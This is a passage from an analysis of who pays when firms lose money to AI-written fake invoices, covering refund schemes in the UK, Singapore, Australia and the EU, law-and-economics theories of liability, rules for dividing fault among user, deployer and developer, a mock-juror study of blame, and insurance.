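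In the rule's first 18 months, banks and payment companies returned £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) and summarised the results in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*. Frontier estimated that the rule had cut losses by £73 million a year and prevented nearly 35,000 scams, or about £2,100 per scam. The companies with the most fraud beforehand improved most. That fits the idea that having to pay makes banks more careful, although those companies also had the most room to improve.

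Frontier found that banks reimburse 97 percent of the claims the PSR rule covers, but only 65 percent of all claims, up from 54 percent before the rule. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains that some losses fall outside the rule's scope or are subject to its limits and exceptions. The regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026.

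Critics of refunds worry about *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), the evaluation found no evidence of significant moral hazard. But most victims who claim are individuals, and a company's accounts department might take less care if a guarantee covered every invoice.

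### Duties in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework makes companies pay only if they have broken a duty. It followed a scam in which about 800 customers of the bank OCBC lost S$13.7 million, an average of about S$17,000 each. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024) says that guidelines in force since 16 December 2024 give banks and telecoms companies specific duties to combat phishing. MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework* describes one of them, a pause of at least 12 hours before a newly activated device can carry out high-risk actions.

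The framework assigns losses by a "waterfall". A bank that failed in any of its duties bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company didn't, the telecoms company bears the loss. If both complied, the customer bears it all, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). Because the loss isn't split by percentage, a telecoms company that failed in its duties can avoid paying if the bank failed too.

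The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing* describes a plan that covers only phishing, and only payments the customer didn't authorise. MariBank adds that the plan excludes card accounts and accounts used for business. It therefore doesn't cover a firm that pays a false invoice, because the firm approved the payment and paid from a business account.

Singapore's experience also shows that checks can delay legitimate payments. Banks must hold payments for at least 24 hours if they spot someone rapidly draining a large balance. In a reply reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Written reply to Singapore parliamentary questions* (2026), the government acknowledged that a substantial number of the payments banks flag are legitimate. The duty also probably wouldn't apply to a single $20,000 payment from a busy company's account.

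On 28 May 2026, the Australian Treasury (2026) announced that Australia's Scams Prevention Framework would apply first to banking, telecommunications and some digital platforms. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Developing the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) describes the central duty as taking reasonable steps against scams. According to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), companies that don't could face penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, and victims could sue them for damages. Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026) says most duties should begin on 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet.

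The Australian government has also proposed refunding verified losses under A$3,000 automatically, without a full investigation. Refunds for larger losses would depend on whether a company broke its duties. Galvin and Kiley (2026) point out in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules* that victims are likely to claim from their bank without helping it identify the platform or telecoms company involved. The bank could then pay for a scam that began elsewhere. The same would happen with an AI-written invoice, since the victim rarely knows which tool wrote it.

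### The EU's new payment rules

The EU has agreed on a regulation that will change what banks owe fraud victims. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that member states adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a European Parliament committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably from late 2028.

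The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) entitles consumers to a full refund if a fraudster posed as their bank, using a phone number or email address that appeared to be the bank's, and persuaded them to pay. The consumer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any claim that the customer was grossly negligent. Consumers don't get this refund if the fraudster posed as a vendor, relative or police officer.

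For payments the customer never authorised, the new regulation would let a bank investigate before refunding if it has good reasons to suspect gross negligence, which is more favourable to banks than the current rules. *Payment services* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a Polish bank that refused to refund about €700 to a customer who had typed her login details into a fake website. The court held in October that, under the current rules, a bank must refund such payments immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, and can try to recover the money afterwards.

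For the six firms, the provision on checking payees' names matters more. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before sending a euro transfer, and the new regulation extends this to all credit transfers. A clerk who enters the real vendor's name with the fraudster's account number should get a warning. The reminder is false because the account isn't the vendor's, and this check tests for that, which no writing tool can do.

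But the clerk can ignore the warning, and a good writing tool could draft an explanation for the mismatch, such as that a finance company now collects the vendor's bills. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches. If a bank fails to do a required check and the payment goes wrong as a result, it must refund the payer, whether or not the payer is a consumer. Another provision requires the receiving bank to send money back if the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible", and if it doesn't, the payer shouldn't bear the loss. An unusual payment alone isn't a clear enough sign, but a good example would be the account the Oregon city paid into, which the FBI had already had frozen.

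The regulation places lighter duties on the companies that carry the message. Email and telecoms companies must take measures to detect and prevent impersonation fraud, but without monitoring messages indiscriminately. Very large platforms and search engines must check that advertisers of financial services are authorised. Freshfields reports that lawmakers discussed wider liability for such companies but kept only one rule requiring them to pay. A hosting provider must repay a bank that has to refund a fraud if the fraud resulted from illegal content for which the provider has lost its Digital Services Act protection. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, criticises the cooperation duty on companies outside the payment industry as weaker and less systematic than the duty on banks.

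### Would the six firms get their money back?

The answer depends on where the firms are and how big they are.

| Scheme | Who pays | How much | Would the six firms qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Up to £85,000, less up to £100 | Only micro-enterprises that paid another UK account |
| Singapore | The bank, or else the telecoms company, if it broke a duty | The whole loss | No |
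| Australia, from March 2027 | Banks, telecoms companies or platforms that broke their duties | Depends on the breach; automatic refunds proposed below A$3,000 | Possibly, if they are small Australian businesses |
| EU, probably from late 2028 | The customer's bank | The whole payment | Not under the impersonation rule; possibly if a bank skipped the name check or ignored clear signs of fraud |

A British firm with eight employees would lose at most £100 of its $20,000 (about £15,000), and the two banks would each cover roughly half of the rest. A firm with 12 employees could get nothing under the same rule, even if it received the same reminder. The cap wouldn't affect either firm, but it would limit someone like the home buyer in Missouri to recovering less than a tenth of the $1.3 million.

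None of these schemes helps the firms if they are American. Federal law makes banks refund consumers for unauthorised electronic transfers, but it doesn't protect businesses, and it generally doesn't cover payments the customer chose to make. An American bank can usually rely on the account number in a wire transfer unless it knows that the name doesn't match.

None of the four schemes makes a company pay because it supplied an AI writing tool. The British rule covers payment companies, and Singapore's covers banks and telecoms companies. The liability rules in the EU regulation don't mention AI suppliers, though a supplier that also runs a very large search engine has duties in that role. A deployer might argue that even the hosting provider's duty to repay banks doesn't apply to it because its model composed the text, but that fact also weakens its claim to immunity. The duty doesn't cover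 false invoices anyway, because it applies only to refunds for unauthorised payments and bank impersonation.

Australia's scheme would probably be the easiest to extend. The Australian Treasury's *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) limited the draft list of platforms to social media, search engines and instant messaging, so writing apps are left out. But the government describes these as the first sectors, and it can add others. If it added AI writing tools, the deployer in variant B would have to take reasonable steps against scams, and any victim the framework covers could sue if the deployer didn't.

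## Dividing one loss among several parties

Suppose the six firms are American, so no refund scheme would help them. They sue the deployer and the developer and win, but nobody can find the user. The court still has to decide how much of the $120,000 the deployer and the developer each owe, and states have very different rules for this. Economists have mostly worked on the prior question of who should bear a loss if the aim is to prevent harm at a reasonable cost.

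### The cheapest cost avoider

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) suggest that when nobody is sure whether an activity is worth the harm it does, the cost should fall on the party best placed to judge. For accidents and pollution, that is usually the party that can avoid the harm most cheaply, which lawyers now call the *cheapest cost avoider*. If a court can't tell who that is, it should put the cost on the party that could most easily pay the cheapest avoider to act.

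In an article the same year, Calabresi and Hirschoff turned this idea into a test for strict liability. Learned Hand's test has a judge weigh precautions against losses, but Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the judge decide only which party is in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. That party would then pay for any losses it chose not to prevent.

In the invented case, a five-minute phone call to the vendor would have cost each firm only about $2.50 in staff time. But a firm doesn't know in advance which message is false, so it has to call about every changed bank account. If all 3,000 recipients make ten such calls a year, the calls cost $75,000. The account reviews described earlier cost about $5,700, including delays to honest customers, and prevent roughly $100,000 of the loss. On these numbers, the deployer is the cheapest avoider in variant B. (The calls do have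 one advantage, which is that they also stop false invoices written by hand or with another tool.)

In variant A the deployer has nothing suspicious to review, and in variant C there is no deployer. In both, the party that could prevent the loss at the lowest cost is probably the firm itself or its bank. The test is meant to prevent losses and doesn't consider who deserves sympathy, so this result may seem hard on the victims.

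Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, point out a weakness in the cheapest-avoider test when either of two parties could prevent an accident. If they can't see each other's costs, neither can predict which of them a court will later call the cheapest avoider. A deployer might assume that accounts departments phone vendors to check invoices, while the accounts department assumes that somebody filters out the fake ones, so neither does anything.

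### Defendants without enough money

Even the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost won't take extra care to avoid liability it can't pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since they can't lose more than $30,000, they take only as much care as they would to avoid a $30,000 accident.

In Shavell's model, the best level of care *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level and *L* is the loss. A risk-neutral party with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so it takes less care.

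The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose that reviewing accounts would cost a small deployer $10,000 a year and cut its yearly chance of enabling a $120,000 fraud from 20 percent to 10 percent. The reviews would save victims an average of $12,000 a year, so they are worth doing. If the deployer has only $60,000 in assets, it won't do them under strict liability, because they would reduce its expected liability by only 10 percent of $60,000, or $6,000. Under negligence, a deployer that does the reviews avoids liability completely. This saves it 20 percent of $60,000, or $12,000, so it does them. A deployer with only $30,000 would skip the reviews under either rule.

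One of Shavell's remedies for accidents, extending liability to somebody connected with the injurer, also applies to fraud, even though a fraudster intends the harm. He expects it to reduce risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control the injurer's behavior. The deployer in variant B has that control but perhaps not much money. The developer in variant C may have billions of dollars but can't control the user, so liability could influence only its earlier decision to release the model.

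Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates defendants who can't pay from defendants who aren't caught, two problems that earlier economists had treated as one. The distinction is useful for AI tools. A law could make small deployers buy insurance, but a fraudster using a false name would ignore it. Identity checks might help catch the fraudster, but they wouldn't make a deployer any more able to pay.

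### Gatekeepers and honest customers

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considered when the law should penalise people who didn't commit a wrong but could have prevented it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. He defined gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. He argued that gatekeeper liability makes sense when ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to refuse. In his view, the gatekeepers must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, and the wrongdoers must not be able to find someone else who will cooperate.

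The deployer in variant B meets most of these conditions. Police seldom catch fraudsters, the deployer earns subscription fees from this one, and account reviews are cheap. But if one app turns a fraudster away, they can use a rival app or an open-weight model. Banks are better gatekeepers in this respect, because a fraudster can manage without an AI tool but needs some way to receive money.

Gatekeepers can also be too strict. In the earlier example, a deployer that earned $300 from an average account and paid for every $120,000 fraud would close any account with more than a 1 in 400 chance of being fraudulent. But suppose an account is worth $6,000 to an honest customer. Twenty honest accounts would then produce $120,000 of benefit, enough to balance one fraud, so accounts with up to a 1 in 21 chance of fraud are worth serving. The deployer still closes every account above 1 in 400 because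 it pays for the fraud, while the customers keep most of the benefit.

The deployer could try charging risky customers more. If a customer has a 1 in 100 chance of committing fraud, the expected loss is $1,200, and a customer who gains $6,000 might pay that. But honest customers could switch to a cheaper foreign app or a free model, while a fraudster would pay $1,200 to make $120,000. The deployer could end up with a higher proportion of fraudsters.

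Without any liability, by contrast, the deployer has no financial reason to close even an account that is almost certainly fraudulent, because it earns $300 from a fraudster too. A negligence rule can avoid both problems if the court has a reasonable idea of what honest use is worth when it decides how careful the deployer had to be.

### A model of liability for AI mistakes

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), compares making the developer liable with making the *operator* liable. The operator is someone, such as a doctor or engineer, who uses AI to decide whether to do something that could harm other people. The AI sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a plausible answer based on false information. The developer can spend money on making it more accurate, but the operator can't observe this. The operator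 can pay to double-check the AI's answer, though the check misses some errors.

If the operator is liable, it checks whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer has no reason to improve the AI, because customers can't see the improvement, so they won't pay extra for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but this distorts the operator's incentive to check. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be better overall only if it leads the operator to check. Once the AI is accurate enough that checking isn't worthwhile, developer liability is better.

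In a numerical example, their formulas imply that a liable operator checks the AI's go-ahead if the AI is reliable between about 14 and 89 percent of the time. The operator avoids the risky activity if the AI is less reliable than that, and trusts the AI without checking if it is more reliable. If the developer is liable instead, the operator never checks. With different numbers, developer liability can reduce the use of AI, because an operator who cares about its reputation may realise that it won't check if the developer pays for the harm, and decide not to take the risk.

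The model doesn't cover deliberate misuse. The operator in it doesn't know whether the activity will cause harm, but the user in the invented case knows that the bank details are false. A more accurate app wouldn't have helped the six firms, because the app reproduced the fraudster's account number perfectly. The model would fit a case in which an honest vendor's app garbled the vendor's account number.

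De Chiara and colleagues also assume that both parties can pay for all the harm, and they say the best rule would change if one couldn't. They cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier in which it can be desirable for a manufacturer to cover whatever its product's user can't pay. A user who has disappeared pays nothing, so under such a rule the supplier would owe the entire loss and would in effect insure every fraud committed with its tool.

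### Three ways to divide $120,000

Suppose the jury in the six firms' case assigns 85 percent of the fault to the user, 10 percent to the deployer, 5 percent to the developer and none to the firms. The developer's share favors the firms, since the developer probably did nothing wrong in variant B unless someone had told it about the account. Suppose also that carelessness by both the deployer and the developer contributed to all six payments. If three firms had paid before the first complaint arrived, the court might have only $60,000 to divide.

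Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. The deployer owes $12,000, the developer owes $6,000, and neither owes any of the user's $102,000 share.

Under *joint and several liability*, the firms can collect the whole $120,000 from either company. A company that pays more than its share can then claim *contribution*, or partial repayment, from the other.

Under *reallocation*, the court divides the missing party's share among the others. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that American law much more often divides that share in proportion to fault than equally. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court raised two defendants' shares from 10 and 40 percent to 20 and 80 percent. The deployer in the invented case has twice the developer's fault, so it pays twice as much.

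| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Six firms receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $120,000 | Up to $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |

With several liability, each firm gets $3,000, of which $2,000 comes from the deployer and $1,000 from the developer. Few firms would hire a lawyer for that, which also weakens the deterrent. The deployer would spend about $1,600 on staff time to review accounts and save $10,000, its 10 percent share of the $100,000 in losses the reviews would prevent. But it saves that money only if victims would otherwise have sued.

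Joint and several liability can be harsh on a company with a small share of the fault. If the deployer is also bankrupt, the developer pays $120,000, 20 times its share. Supporters reply that somebody has to bear the missing user's share, and that a careless company has a weaker claim to avoid it than a firm that did nothing wrong.

Many states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to defendants above a certain share of the fault. In Pennsylvania the threshold is 60 percent, far above the deployer's 10 percent. States with several liability usually let the jury assign fault to someone who isn't in court, so the deployer's lawyers would spend much of the trial arguing that the user was at fault.

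The type of claim can also change the result. Many states that otherwise use several liability make exceptions for people who act together, so the firms might collect everything from the deployer if they proved that it knowingly helped the fraudster. Under another exception, in the third Restatement of Torts, a defendant who fails to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share. This exception fits variant B well, but that part of the Restatement deals with injury and property damage, so a judge would have to extend it to lost money.

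### When the firms are partly at fault

The deployer would argue that the firms should have phoned their vendors. If the jury agreed, it might assign 10 percent of the fault to the firms, 75 percent to the user, 10 percent to the deployer and 5 percent to the developer.

Most states use some form of *comparative negligence*, which reduces the victims' award by their own share of the fault. The victims would then receive $108,000 under joint and several liability. Under several liability they would still receive $18,000, because the companies' shares haven't changed.

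Reallocation can cost the firms much more if the court includes them when it divides the user's 75 percent, as a California appeals court included an injured driver in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983). The firms, the deployer and the developer have 25 percent of the fault between them:

- Firms: 10 ÷ 25 = 40 percent, or $48,000 of the loss
- Deployer: 10 ÷ 25 = 40 percent, or $48,000
- Developer: 5 ÷ 25 = 20 percent, or $24,000

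The firms would therefore receive $72,000. A finding of 10 percent fault costs them $48,000, because they also take on part of the missing fraudster's share.

A few states, including Maryland, still use *contributory negligence*, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing from a careless defendant. More states bar recovery only when the victim's fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. The six firms could get different results, because a jury would judge each one separately. A firm that paid despite a warning from its bank might lose its whole claim, while one that phoned the number printed on the false reminder might lose only a small part.

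### What victims can recover when the model is open-weight

Variant C has no deployer, so the developer is the only company the firms can sue. The developer probably wasn't at fault, and if it wasn't, the firms recover nothing, whichever rule applies.

If a jury assigned the developer 5 percent and the user 95 percent, the firms would receive $6,000 under several liability, or $1,000 each. Under joint and several liability or reallocation, the developer would owe the full $120,000, even if the jury had assigned it only 1 percent. The developer would then have to worry that a jury that felt sorry for the firms might find it slightly careless.

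The firms would first have to identify the developer. In variant B they can ask a court to order the deployer to hand over its account records. In variant C the only records are on the fraudster's computer, so the firms may never learn which model wrote the reminders, or whether any model did.

American courts have occasionally helped victims who couldn't identify the company responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim by a woman who said a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her cancer. She couldn't tell which company had made it, so the court held that each manufacturer she sued could be liable in proportion to its market share. But those companies had made essentially the same drug, whereas open-weight models differ in their abilities and safeguards, and nobody keeps reliable figures on how much each contributes to fraud.

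Even when the developer can be identified, it may be a university group with no money or a company in a country that won't enforce an American judgment. Stricter liability for hosted apps could make this problem more common by pushing fraudsters towards open-weight models. Fraud might fall overall if the trouble of switching deters some of them, but the remaining victims would be less likely to recover anything.

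### How mock jurors divide the blame

All these calculations start from percentages that a jury has to choose. Some jurors may want to blame the AI itself, which the law doesn't allow because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't pay anyone. Nguyen and colleagues tested who receives that blame instead in an experiment reported in November 2026.

They recruited 199 people in the United States and gave each of them two of four invented cases, in which a victim lost $100,000. The cases involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The experiment had three phases:

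1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI couldn't bear legal fault, and divided it again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed who would owe what.

In the first phase, 36 percent of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. When they had to remove the AI from their answers, they often shifted part of its blame to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call this *blame leakage*. By one measure, it occurred in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, and by another, in 27 percent.

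The 73 percent and 27 percent figures differ because the researchers compared answers with a different baseline for each. One participant first gave 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. For the 73 percent figure, the researchers assumed that the deployer should take over all of the AI's blame, which would give 10, 55 and 35. For the 27 percent figure, they assumed that everyone's share should grow in proportion, to about 12, 47 and 41. The participant switched to 25, 30 and 45, lowering the deployer's share even though there was more blame to divide, and this counts as leakage on both measures.

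The 27 percent figure is better evidence that people shift blame away from deployers. The other measure can count someone as shifting blame when they have only scaled up all the shares equally, without changing their mind about anybody.

The fake-kidnapping case is the only one about fraud. A fan of a TikTok influencer faked several recordings in which she cried that kidnappers had taken her. He made one with an AI tool and the rest with ordinary voice-cloning software, then posted them on a fan forum. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid $100,000 without calling her. The police never found the scammer and couldn't tell which recording he had used.

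Participants blamed the AI in only 16 percent of their answers to this case, compared with nearly 40 percent in the leaked manuscript case. In the second phase, the average answer was close to the division the researchers had designed the case to suggest: 20 percent for the victims, 80 percent for the user and nothing for the deployer.

We can infer little from this about a deployer like the one in variant B. The researchers wrote the case so that the deployer hadn't contributed to the harm, while the deployer in variant B ignored two complaints. The user in the experiment was a careless fan who knew nothing about the scam, and participants couldn't assign any fault to the scammer. In the invented case, the user is the fraudster and takes most of the blame. People may also react differently to a cloned voice than to a polite letter. The leakage figures combine all four cases, and only about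 15 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI came from the kidnapping case.

Critics of joint and several liability worry that jurors will invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Nguyen and colleagues found few signs of this in their third phase. When participants had learned a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as joint and several liability, only 4 percent of their answers moved across the cut-off, compared with 2 percent in the control group. But participants didn't know whether the user could pay, while real jurors who hear that the fraudster has vanished can probably guess that the company will pay.

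### Colorado's rule and a proposed exception

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law under which, according to Nguyen and colleagues, courts will divide responsibility between AI developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule takes effect in January 2027 but applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions, such as hiring, that automated technology influenced, so it wouldn't cover false invoices. Colorado's general rule for negligence is already several liability, so the six firms would probably collect no more than $18,000 there.

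Nguyen and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability when two or more parties unintentionally cause a single harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. If jurors shifted blame from the deployer to a user with no money, the victim could still collect the user's share from the deployer. They cite Nevada and Oregon as precedents, since both states generally use several liability but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

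The researchers' evidence only partly supports this. Joint liability doesn't help when jurors shift blame to the victim, and that was the only shift in about a quarter of the answers that had blamed the AI. The researchers also accept that the exception could burden small AI companies.

The exception may not cover fraud, because it concerns unintentional actions and the fraudster acted on purpose. If only the deployer was careless, it would have no other party to share liability with. If the developer was careless too, a court would have to decide whether the two companies jointly owed the full $120,000 or only their combined 15 percent.

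### Who should buy the insurance?

Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the insurance argument for supplier liability in 1944. In a passage quoted by Nguyen and colleagues, he wrote that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the expense among the public as "a cost of doing business". If 100 of an app's million accounts each caused a $120,000 loss, covering those losses would cost $12 per account, plus the insurer's expenses. The deployer could afford that if it earned $300 from each account.

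Traynor was writing about a waitress injured by an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. A business that might lose $20,000 can insure itself more easily than she could. If six out of 3,000 firms lose that much in a year, the average loss is $40 per firm. Many insurers already offer cover for payments that employees are tricked into making, though often with low limits and on condition that the business verifies new bank details. This insurance pays out regardless of who or what wrote the message, so it works in variant C too. An insurer that has paid many victims can also sue the deployer in their place, and might pursue shares of $2,000 that a single firm would not think worth pursuing.

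Small deployers have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 claim, 70% of the premium covers losses they could never have paid. A law could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out some businesses that have few assets but ought to be able to operate. He also finds that compulsory insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can observe their precautions, and less careful if it can't. An insurer could easily check whether an app lists accounts that use many business names, but would have more trouble finding out whether the staff take complaints seriously.

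The deployer would also need the right insurance policy. Ordinary business liability insurance covers injury and property damage, not money that a stranger lost to fraud. Policies for technology companies may cover financial losses but usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. Proof that the deployer knew about the fraud could therefore make it liable for the full $120,000 and leave it without insurance for that loss.
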